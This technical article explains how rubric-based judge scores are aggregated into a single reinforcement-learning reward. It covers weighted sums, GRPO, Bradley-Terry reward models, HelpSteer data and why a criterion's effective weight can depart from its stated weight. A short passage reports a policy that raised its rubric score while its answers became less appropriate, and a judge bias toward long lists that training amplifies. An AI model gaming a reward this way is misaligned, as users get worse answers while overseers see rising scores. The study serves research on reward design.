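# Combining judge scores on several criteria into one training reward, and how well the result matches human preference

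## From several judge scores to one reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, the answers are scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A program can score a sum or a piece of code by checking the result. No such program exists for medical advice, essays or summaries, where people care about several things and disagree about how much each matters. Developers increasingly have a second language model, the judge, score such answers using a written list of criteria.

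Each item on that list is a criterion, and the whole list, often with a number beside each item for its importance, is a rubric. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts to put in a museum exhibit. Its ten criteria include naming exactly five artefacts, choosing each from a different culture and period, and avoiding unnecessary detail. The judge's verdict on one criterion for one answer is a criterion score. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish "atomic" criteria, where the judge decides yes or no whether an answer does something, from "analytic" criteria, where the judge marks on a scale how well the answer does it.

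### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each answer it writes during training a rollout. In a training step, the policy writes a group of rollouts, say 16, for a prompt. The judge scores every rollout on every criterion, so eight criteria produce 128 scores per prompt. An aggregation rule then combines each rollout's eight scores into a single number, the reward. The training algorithm compares the 16 rewards, adjusts the policy's parameters, and moves on to the next prompts.

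Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this loop on science questions. In their sample of the data, each rubric had 6 to 11 criteria. Their judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a simple classifier on top, fitted to the verdicts of the much larger GPT-4o. With this judge, the policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 out of 1. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts brought the policy to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing only the judge, with the rubrics and training strategy fixed, substantially changed the resulting policies' scores in both medicine and science.

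The formal reason for combining the judge's eight scores into one number is that the training objective is an average. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes policy optimisation as a search for the policy with the highest expected reward over prompts and answers, which requires rewards that can be put in order. Single numbers have an order, but pairs such as (9, 4) and (6, 9) do not without a rule for comparing them.

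The training update also requires a single number for each rollout. In the basic calculation that Lambert describes, each rollout has a multiplier. A positive multiplier makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. A rollout with excellent facts and muddled prose still gets only one multiplier, so something must determine how much facts count relative to prose before the update.

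### The weighted sum

The usual way to fix that rate is a weighted sum, divided by the total of the weights:

r = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

The index k runs over the criteria, s_k is the answer's score on criterion k, w_k is that criterion's weight, and r is the scalar reward. Σ means "add up over all criteria". Dividing by the total weight turns the sum into a weighted average, so answers to a prompt with twelve criteria do not get larger rewards than answers to a prompt with five just because there are more criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which much later work cites as the source of this formula, divides by the total weight to make rewards comparable across prompts. If the criterion scores are yes or no, counted as 1 and 0, and all weights are equal, the reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. *RubricArmor* uses this version.

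Some rubrics include pitfalls, which are errors that should lower the score. *RAR^2* (2026) includes their negative weights in the numerator but leaves them out of the denominator. Take two wanted features with weights 5 and 3 and a pitfall with weight −2. An answer with both features and the error gets (5 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.75, and an answer with only the error gets −0.25. Xie and colleagues instead reword the pitfall as something to avoid and give it a weight of +2, so the same two answers get 0.8 and 0. A flawless answer gets 1 under both conventions, but lower scores are spaced differently, so "the normalised weighted sum" is not quite the same function in every paper.

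*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls this kind of linear aggregation the default and distinguishes the choice of weights from the choice of aggregation rule. Weights rescale each criterion's contribution. The aggregation rule determines how each score is mapped and combined, and a designer can change it without changing the weights.

Combining verdicts on several criteria into one reward discards information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same reward. With equal weights, for example, an answer that fails only on safety gets the same reward as one that fails only on formatting.

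The choice of weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a rubric scores correctness and clarity, each out of 10. Answer A scores 9 on correctness and 4 on clarity, while answer B scores 6 and 9. With equal weights, A gets 6.5 and B gets 7.5, so B wins. With the same scores but weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on clarity, A gets 7.5 and B gets 6.9, so A wins.

If correctness has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, A's reward is 4 + 5w and B's is 9 − 3w. The two are equal at w = 0.625, where both answers get 7.125. Below that weight, B gets the higher reward because its five-point advantage in clarity outweighs its three-point deficit in correctness. Making up for a low score on one criterion with a high score on another is called compensation, and every weighted sum with positive weights allows it. The four scores can't determine whether 0.5 or 0.7 is the better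 weight, so the choice has to come from a person's decision or from data about what people prefer.

### From rewards to an update: GRPO

The algorithm that most often consumes these rewards is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics problems. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt, together with the attempt itself, as the yardstick. For rollout i in a group, the advantage is

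A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and this advantage is the multiplier in the update. In the basic version every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same one. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and added a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose answers A and B belong to a group of four. Answer C scores 5 on both criteria and answer D scores 9 on both, so their rewards are 5 and 9 whatever the weights.

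| Answer | Correctness, clarity | Reward, equal weights | Advantage | Reward, correctness at 0.7 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 4 | 6.5 | −0.34 | 7.5 | +0.28 |
| B | 6, 9 | 7.5 | +0.34 | 6.9 | −0.14 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5.0 | −1.37 | 5.0 | −1.46 |
| D | 9, 9 | 9.0 | +1.37 | 9.0 | +1.33 |

With equal weights, the group's mean is 7.0 and its standard deviation is about 1.46. Training makes B more likely and A less likely. With the heavier weight on correctness, the mean is 7.1, and training makes A more likely and B less likely. The change in weight affects which of these two mixed answers the policy learns to imitate, but training treats the clear best and clear worst answers nearly the same as before. The formula depends only on relative distances within the group, so adding ten points to all four rewards or doubling them would change nothing. If all four rollouts had the same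 reward, every deviation from the mean would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing about the criteria from that prompt.

### Reward models and preference labels

Rubric scores are a fairly recent source of the scalar reward. The older source is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number without first scoring separate criteria. Developers usually build it by adding a small output layer to a language model.

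Its training data are preference labels. A person, or a model standing in for a person, sees two answers to one prompt, and the label records which was better, without a score or a reason. Xie and colleagues describe this as collapsing all the criteria into a single comparison. If a label favours B over A, we can't tell from it whether B won because it was clearer or despite problems with its facts.

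To get from such labels to a number per answer, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If a reward model gave A 6.5 and B 7.5, the difference would be −1 and the predicted chance that people prefer A would be 27%. If it gave A 7.5 and B 6.9, the chance would be 65%. Lambert stresses that only the difference matters, so rewards of 106.5 and 107.5 would also give 27%.

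In training, the developer starts from the labels and adjusts the reward model to make them as probable as possible under the formula. This means minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the labelled pairs. If people chose B and the model scores B higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If the model instead scores A higher by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

The numbers above need caution because a weighted sum of judge scores gets its scale from the marking scheme. A reward model instead learns its scale from the labels, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a definite rate of agreement among people. If the judge had marked out of 1 instead of 10, the equal-weight difference between A and B would be −0.1, and the same formula would give a near-even 48%.

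### How rubrics came into training

Lambert traces the modern method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using a reward learned from people's choices between clips of gameplay. From 2019, researchers applied the idea to language models, first on narrow tasks and then on summarisation and instruction following. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern of fitting one reward model to preference labels, and ChatGPT used the same method with small changes.

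Many researchers soon found a single number too coarse. Some collected ratings on several attributes of an answer, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Others wrote the standards down. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, a model chose between answers using written principles, though its output was still a preference label. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits work from 2024 on rule-based rewards with showing that natural-language rules could contribute directly to the reward.

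By Lambert's account, developers moved to a separate rubric for each prompt in late 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning had just produced large gains in mathematics and code, where programs can verify the result, and developers wanted something nearly as checkable for other tasks. Writing rubrics by hand is slow. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Language models therefore draft most training rubrics, one prompt at a time.

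By 2026 the practice had spread well beyond chat. Shan and Shao tabulate 19 methods, including some for agents that carry out long tasks and others for images and speech. Eight of the 19 train with GRPO and a ninth with an extension of it. The aggregation rule seems less settled than the word "default" implies. The table lists a weighted sum for only two methods, and the others use such things as learned combinations, weights that account for correlated criteria, or scores for successive stages of a task. There is less evidence about commercial use. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but note that developers only partly document these practices.

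### Ranking answers and surviving training

A combined score can match human preference in two senses, and matching in one does not guarantee matching in the other.

The first concerns answers that already exist. Researchers take pairs of answers for which they know the human preference and calculate the pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the preferred answer has the higher combined score. If people prefer A to B, equal weights get that pair wrong and a correctness weight of 0.7 gets it right. Even here, it matters what the human was asked. Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 100 answers and found 90.9% weighted agreement on individual criteria and 96.0% agreement on which answer of a pair was better. Those figures are high, but they come from only 50 pairs and measure how well the judge applies a given rubric. They don't show whether the rubric and its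 weights capture what a reader would want.

The second question arises once a policy has trained on the score, because training changes the answers that the score has to rank. A judge that slightly overrates long lists may do little harm among ordinary answers, where long lists are rare, but a policy trained to raise its reward will write more of them. The rise from 0.232 to 0.643 in the experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that a policy can learn to raise its rubric score, but people might like the resulting answers more, less or the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a case where the answers got worse. After training on an additive rubric reward, the policy's answers covered more of the required points, but their appropriateness, measured on physicians' criteria kept out of training, fell below that of the untrained model.

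## What a scalar reward carries that a preference label does not

When a judge scores 16 rollouts for a prompt, the combined rewards rank all 16, which gives an order for each of the 120 pairs among them. The rewards also show how far apart any two rollouts are. A preference label records only which of two answers won. Ranking 16 rollouts from labels takes many comparisons, and the labels may not fit any ranking, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scalar rewards can't represent such a cycle, so putting human choices on a single scale loses that information.

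The size of a difference in quality matters when a change improves some answers and worsens others. Suppose a new version of a policy corrects a wrong dose in one medical answer but writes two other answers a little less smoothly. Preference labels on the three prompts would favour the old version two to one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) proves that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can systematically find the model people prefer most, because the comparisons don't show how much better one answer is than the other. Whitfill therefore collected 25,000 judgements of answer quality expressed as willingness to pay. Models fine-tuned with these judgements beat models trained on comparisons alone on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

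Money gives those judgements a common unit. A judge's scores out of ten also have a magnitude, but two points of clarity may not matter as much to a reader as two points of correctness.

Training may not use the size of a reward difference either. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so in a group of two rollouts the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.1 or by 5. In groups of three or more, the advantages keep the relative spacing of the rewards. In the earlier group of four with equal weights, answer D had four times the advantage of answer B.

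### The constant that labels leave open

Since only differences count in the Bradley-Terry formula, labels leave part of the reward undetermined. Take a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, and add c(x), a number that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to a reward model's scores doesn't change the predicted probability of any label or the training loss. Each label compares two answers to the same prompt, so more labels cannot determine c(x), which can be +100 for one prompt and −3 for the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

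Enough preference labels can determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites extensive statistical work showing that maximum likelihood, the fitting method described earlier, recovers the true parameters when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If 65% of readers prefer A to B, the implied difference in reward is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62.

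So we can recover some information about the size of the gap between two answers when many people judge the same pair, or when a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs. But this size measures how reliably people agree, which can differ from how much they care. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so the formula gives the pair a large gap even if people care little about the typo.

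### What a label rules out about the weights

In the running example, answer A (9 on correctness, 4 on clarity) gets a higher reward than B (6 and 9) only when the weight on correctness is above 0.625. If we trust the judge's scores and the weighted sum, a label in favour of A shows only that the weight is above this threshold, so it could equally be 0.63 or 0.95.

Labels on other pairs narrow the range:

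| Preferred answer (correctness, clarity) | Rejected answer | Weights that fit the label | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4 | 6, 9 | above 0.625 | 0.625 to 1 |
| 7, 8 | 9, 3 | below 0.714 | 0.625 to 0.714 |
| 8, 5 | 6, 9 | above 0.667 | 0.667 to 0.714 |
| 9, 9 | 5, 5 | any | 0.667 to 0.714 |

The last label teaches us nothing about the weights because the preferred answer is better on both criteria. The informative pairs are those where the criteria disagree and the choice is close. For any number of criteria, a label in favour of A imposes the condition

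Σ w_k (s_k(A) − s_k(B)) > 0

where s_k(A) is A's score on criterion k. Each such condition cuts away part of the set of possible weights. Real labels also contain mistakes and honest disagreements, and eventually no weights satisfy them all, so methods that fit weights to labels look for the most probable weights instead.

None of these labels records which criterion decided the choice. With two criteria, we might guess that correctness did, since A is ahead only there. Now add brevity, on which A scores 8 and B scores 3. Weights of 0.7 on correctness, 0.3 on clarity and 0 on brevity put A ahead by 0.6. Weights of 0 on correctness, 0.4 on clarity and 0.6 on brevity put A ahead by 1.0. A reader who cares most about correctness and one who ignores it can therefore give the same label.

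Xie and colleagues note that comparing the combined scores of two answers yields a pairwise preference, while the criterion scores still show where each answer failed.

### What labels catch and ratings miss

Ratings have gaps of their own. Two NVIDIA datasets show them well because the same answers carry both ratings and preferences.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, mostly real requests that ChatGPT users had shared. Annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more were added when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped about 10% of the samples because the ratings still differed too much.

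After this filtering, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.793 for correctness, but only about 0.43 for coherence and for complexity. Helpfulness and correctness were nearly the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.943, whereas verbosity was almost uncorrelated with helpfulness (0.06).

The annotators had also compared the two answers directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released those judgements in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After rating both answers, each annotator chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could select "neither response is valid". The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result to a whole number from −3 to 3. They excluded the 22% of samples with a result of zero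 from training.

Preferences mostly followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference and the difference in helpfulness. But when two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is probably because the scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is better.

The 45.5% probably overstates how much real difference in quality the ratings missed. If three annotators had to pick a side and chose at random, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and keeping the three most similar judgements out of four or five makes chance agreement even more likely. The guidelines also told annotators to choose the shorter answer when everything else was equal, so some consistent preferences may reflect that instruction.

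Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, compared the two kinds of judgement in 6,667 of the released training pairs. The preferred answer had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494 pairs, the same rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121. The two judgements therefore contradict each other in under 2% of pairs, but a reward equal to the helpfulness rating would leave about one pair in six tied.

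Rubric rewards can be just as coarse. Eight yes-or-no criteria with equal weights allow only nine different rewards, and GRPO gives two rollouts with the same reward the same advantage even if a reader would clearly prefer one.

When comparing responses, annotators also had to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and settle trade-offs in favour of the earlier criterion. Read strictly, this rule means that no amount of clarity makes up for a factual error. A weighted sum with positive weights lets clarity compensate for the error unless the weight on correctness is large enough to prevent it.

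### A matched comparison from 2024

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had ratings and preference labels for the same answers, so they could fairly compare reward models trained on each. All their models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression models learned to predict the ratings by minimising squared error. One version predicted only helpfulness. Another predicted all five attributes, and the researchers combined these predictions into a single reward using weights they had found by search.

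The other models learned from preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, in three versions. Write Δ for the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and m for the annotators' strength of preference, from 1 to 3:

- Plain: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

The plain loss uses only which answer was preferred. The margin loss requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences, while the scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by up to three for them. Suppose annotators found one answer much better than another (m = 3) and the model scores it higher by 1. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13, so the margin loss penalises the model heavily even though it ranks the answers correctly. If the model instead scores the better answer lower by 3, the scaled loss is the largest, at 9.15 against 6.00 for the margin loss.

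The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one answer known to be better. The score is pairwise accuracy averaged over four categories.

| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings, five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
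| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

Training only on which response annotators preferred did worst. Adding how strongly they preferred it, through the scaled loss, did nearly as well as training on ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues concluded that the format of the data matters less than whether the training loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

The differences are small, though. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, which inflates all the scores. Removing 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark lowered the best score from 93.7 to 93.3, more than the 0.3-point gap between helpfulness ratings and scaled preferences.

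There is better evidence that the two signals complement each other. Training the second stage on the annotators' own preferences raised the score to 93.7. When the researchers repeated that stage with pairs made from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than the helpfulness model they started from. The preferences therefore contained information that the ratings did not.

The written justifications explain why one response was preferred, which a label alone does not. A language model classified 77.5% of them as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% as discussing correctness and 8.0% as discussing complexity. Yet a model trained to write the full justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained to output only the winner scored 90.0. Training it to write the justification therefore didn't help it choose, at least with about 6,600 examples.

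A near-tie on one 70-billion-parameter model might not carry over to others. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that reward models trained on the same small dataset performed very differently depending on the base model. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later got an equally close result on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With equal numbers of tuning trials, regression and Bradley-Terry reached pairwise accuracies of 0.745 and 0.748.

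### Turning one signal into the other

Developers often have scalar scores when their training method needs preference pairs, or the reverse. They usually turn scores into pairs to use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model.

The simplest way to turn scores into a preference label is to pick the higher-scoring answer as the winner, which treats a one-point lead the same as a four-point lead. Wang, Dong and colleagues did this with the HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings and discarded ties, which left 7,221 training pairs from about 10,000 prompts.

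Preference pairs made by converting ratings can be poor substitutes for real preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used DPO to train the same 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of data. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers with a reference model's and the score is corrected for length, the model scored 38.1 before this training, 40.4 after training on real preferences, and 32.6 after training on converted ratings. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, its score fell from 55.7 to 52.8 with real preferences and to 47.7 with converted ratings.

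UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, went through a similar conversion. GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness on a ten-point scale. As Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recount, other researchers then averaged the four ratings, took the answer with the highest average as the winner and picked one of the remaining three at random as the loser. This procedure keeps only one of the six possible comparisons between the four answers. The resulting label also doesn't show which criteria the winner did better on. An answer can have the highest average despite the lowest truthfulness rating of the four, and training will then reinforce it as a whole.

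A developer can use the size of the gap between two answers' scores to choose better pairs before reducing each pair to a preference label. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. Its method, rDPO, gives each question its own rubric of essential and additional criteria, with weights from 1 to 3. A judge scores each answer three times, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The method takes the median score for each criterion, then adds up the weighted medians.

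The policy generates 32 answers per question, which the method then pairs. In each pair, the winner must get full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit, and the loser must fail an essential criterion or get partial credit on two. The winner's total must also be at least 5 points higher. The method keeps the four qualifying pairs with the largest gaps and uses no answer more than twice.

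On the researchers' own benchmark, the full method scored 61.01, against 59.48 for the starting model. Choosing random pairs among those that passed the 5-point minimum gave 60.76, and choosing the smallest gaps gave 59.96. Dropping the rules about essential criteria lowered the score further, to 58.36. So which criteria separated the two answers mattered more than the size of the total gap. Once a pair is in the training set, DPO uses neither the criteria nor the gap size, so a gap of 5 counts the same as a gap of 15. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the criterion-level signal outside the training loop and suggest GRPO as a more direct way to use it.

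Converting pairwise verdicts to rewards is easier, but the verdicts don't record how much better the winner was, so the size of the reward has to be made up. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for models that generate and edit images. A vision-language model looks at a small set of human-labelled pairs and writes rubrics explaining why each winner won. A separate check discards rubrics that fail to reproduce the human choice, and a language model merges the rest into one. During training, the policy makes two images for a prompt, and the judge uses the rubric to pick the better one. The winner receives a reward of +λ and the loser −γ, where λ and γ are positive constants, and these rewards are used directly as the advantages.

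With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this training raised the FLUX.1-dev image generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, from 0.66 to 0.80. Its score on DPG-Bench, which uses longer and denser prompts, rose from 83.84 to 85.76. Using the rubric also raised judges' agreement with human choices by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points.

Fixed rewards limit the damage from a wildly inflated score. However, a narrow win gets the same reward as a decisive one, and when both images are bad, training still reinforces one of them. GRPO with two rollouts has the same weaknesses, except that scalar rewards can be tied.

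### Comparing rewards across prompts

The undetermined constant c(x) is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for each prompt, and when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. It matters when a developer compares rewards across prompts, for example by keeping the best 30% of a mixed dataset or setting one pass mark for all prompts.

A Bradley-Terry reward is hard to interpret on its own. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave the RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to about 2.7, and an answer scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A regression model's scores are tied to the rating scale, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt would move the predictions away from the ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues therefore argue that a 4 on one prompt means a better answer than a 2 on another if the model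 learned from ratings, but not if it learned from preferences.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2's validation set, that share was about zero for human ratings (−0.01, as the estimate can be slightly negative) and 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 0.26 for people and 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 reward models and judges. Model scores therefore depend on the prompt much more than human ratings do, whether the models were trained on ratings or preferences.

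Subtracting each prompt's typical score before comparing answers to different prompts made the scores worse at picking out helpful answers in a test on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each. The researchers estimated the typical score from separately generated answers. The 30% of answers with the highest raw scores had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtraction lowered that average by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models, although it left the order within every prompt unchanged.

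So the differences between prompts contain real information about quality, even in models whose training loss doesn't determine c(x). A network that has learned to recognise good answers apparently applies some of that knowledge across prompts. The result comes from a dataset where human ratings vary by prompt, and it might not hold where they don't.

Judges that give ratings directly behaved the same way. Each judge's score for an answer was the average of ten ratings. On HelpSteer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a between-prompt share of 0.60, and its selections lost 0.10 points after subtraction. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a share of 0.55, and its selections lost 0.22 points.

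Training on ratings helped in its own right. In a controlled experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained without the part of the regression loss that ties a prompt's average score to its average rating. Pairwise accuracy rose slightly, from 0.753 to 0.761, but the selected answers were 0.118 points worse. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this decline because it never compares answers to different prompts.

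A fixed threshold transfers poorly between datasets. For five of the six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Rubric rewards can also be hard to compare across prompts, because each prompt may have its own criteria. Dividing by the total weight gives all rewards the same range, but 0.8 on a lenient rubric can still be easier to reach than 0.5 on a demanding one.

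The effect of this on a trained policy is less clear. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected preference-training data in two ways, by raw scores and by scores with each prompt's average subtracted, and the two sets overlapped only modestly. The resulting policies each won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model they started from, and the judges showed no preference between the two policies.

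## Why a criterion's stated weight can differ from its real influence

A criterion's influence on the combined reward depends on how much the judge's scores for it vary, as well as on its weight. Suppose a rubric gives correctness and clarity a weight of 0.5 each. For one prompt's rollouts, the clarity scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, while the correctness scores are all close to 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Clarity then accounts for nearly all the differences between the combined rewards, and for most of what the policy learns from that prompt.

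### Spread

If the criterion scores are uncorrelated and the weights sum to 1, the variance of the reward is a sum of separate contributions:

Var(r) = Σ w_k² σ_k²

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of the scores on criterion k. The correlation between those scores and the reward is w_k σ_k / √Var(r), so a criterion's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. In the example, the products are 0.5 × 4 = 2 for clarity and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for correctness, a ratio of 8 to 1. Clarity correlates with the reward at 0.99 and correctness at 0.12. Weights of 1/9 on clarity and 8/9 on correctness would give them equal influence.

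Psychologists knew this problem from university admissions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades make almost no difference to the totals. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to weight such variables equally without first standardising them by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

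A judge lowers a criterion's effective weight when it compresses scores on that criterion more than on the others, because smaller differences between rollouts have less effect on the combined reward. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared language models with trained human raters on four sets of English essays. On two of the sets, all 11 models marked strong essays more harshly, relative to the human scores, than weak ones, which narrows the gap between them. Uniform harshness doesn't have this effect, since taking two points off every rollout's clarity score lowers all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

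For yes-or-no criteria, the spread of scores depends on how many rollouts pass. If a share p passes, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when 8 of 16 rollouts pass, 0.24 when 15 pass and zero when all do. A safety criterion that 15 rollouts pass therefore has about half as much influence on the group's ranking as an equally weighted formatting criterion that 8 pass, although the one unsafe rollout still loses the full weight of the safety criterion.

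GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct this, because it comes after the addition and rescales all the criteria together. Some training methods standardise each criterion within the group before adding, but this can amplify noise. If all 16 rollouts are about equally correct, the small differences in their correctness scores may be mostly noise from the judge, and standardising makes that noise as influential as real differences in clarity.

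### Reward gain

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, from November 2026, separates real differences from noise. Its judge answers yes or no to the question of whether an answer meets a criterion. The score D is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", so it is positive when the judge leans towards yes and grows with the judge's confidence. The reward gain of criterion k is

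Δ_k = (average D for answers that meet the criterion) − (average D for answers that do not)

A criterion's influence on the reward depends on both its weight and its gain, which is how much the judge's average score on that criterion rises when an answer really meets it. If criterion k has weight w_k and gain Δ_k, meeting it raises the reward by w_k Δ_k on average. With equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 20 therefore adds four times as much as one with a gain of 5. Measuring the gain requires people or a stronger model to label which answers really meet the criterion.

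The spread of a criterion's scores depends partly on its gain. If a share θ of the answers meets the criterion, the variance of its scores is Δ²θ(1 − θ) plus the noise variance. A criterion with a large gain and little noise can therefore have the same spread as one with a small gain and a lot of noise.

With the small open model Mistral-7B as the judge, gains on PointRubric, the labelled dataset from Xie and colleagues, averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as an equally weighted criterion whose gain is one standard deviation below it.

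To see what this does to a ranking, write each score as

D_ik = a_k + Δ_k Y_ik + ε_ik

where Y_ik is 1 if answer i meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, a_k is the average score of answers that fail, and ε_ik is what remains. For K equally weighted criteria, the difference between two answers' rewards then splits exactly into three parts:

r_i − r_j = B + G + E

- B = Δ̄ (S_i − S_j) / K, where S is the number of criteria an answer meets and Δ̄ is the average gain. This would be the whole difference if all gains were equal and there were no noise.
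- G = (1/K) Σ (Δ_k − Δ̄)(Y_ik − Y_jk). It is positive when answer i's advantages lie on criteria with large gains, and negative when answer j's do.
- E = (1/K) Σ (ε_ik − ε_jk), the difference in noise.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 2 and 3, which average 5. Answer i meets the second and third, and answer j meets only the first. Without noise, B is 5/3 ≈ 1.67 in favour of i, because i meets more criteria. But G is −3.33, because the one criterion j meets has the largest gain. The total is −1.67, so j gets the higher reward. If i had instead met the first and second criteria and j the third, G would be +1.33 and i's reward would be higher by 3.

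G also mattered in the real data. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores put 99.00% of pairs in the right order when G was positive and 86.44% when it was negative. The order counted as right if the answer meeting more criteria ranked higher. This standard is cleaner than human preference and may differ from it.

### Why equal gains made the ranking worse

The rewards ranked answers less accurately when the researchers tried the obvious remedy, rescaling each criterion so that failing answers average 0 and successful ones average 1. They did this with the true labels, which a developer would rarely have during training. On PointRubric, the share of prompts with all candidate answers in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14% on PointRubric and from 36.99% to 21.95% on RubricHub-6, a harder set with 16 criteria and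 six answers per prompt.

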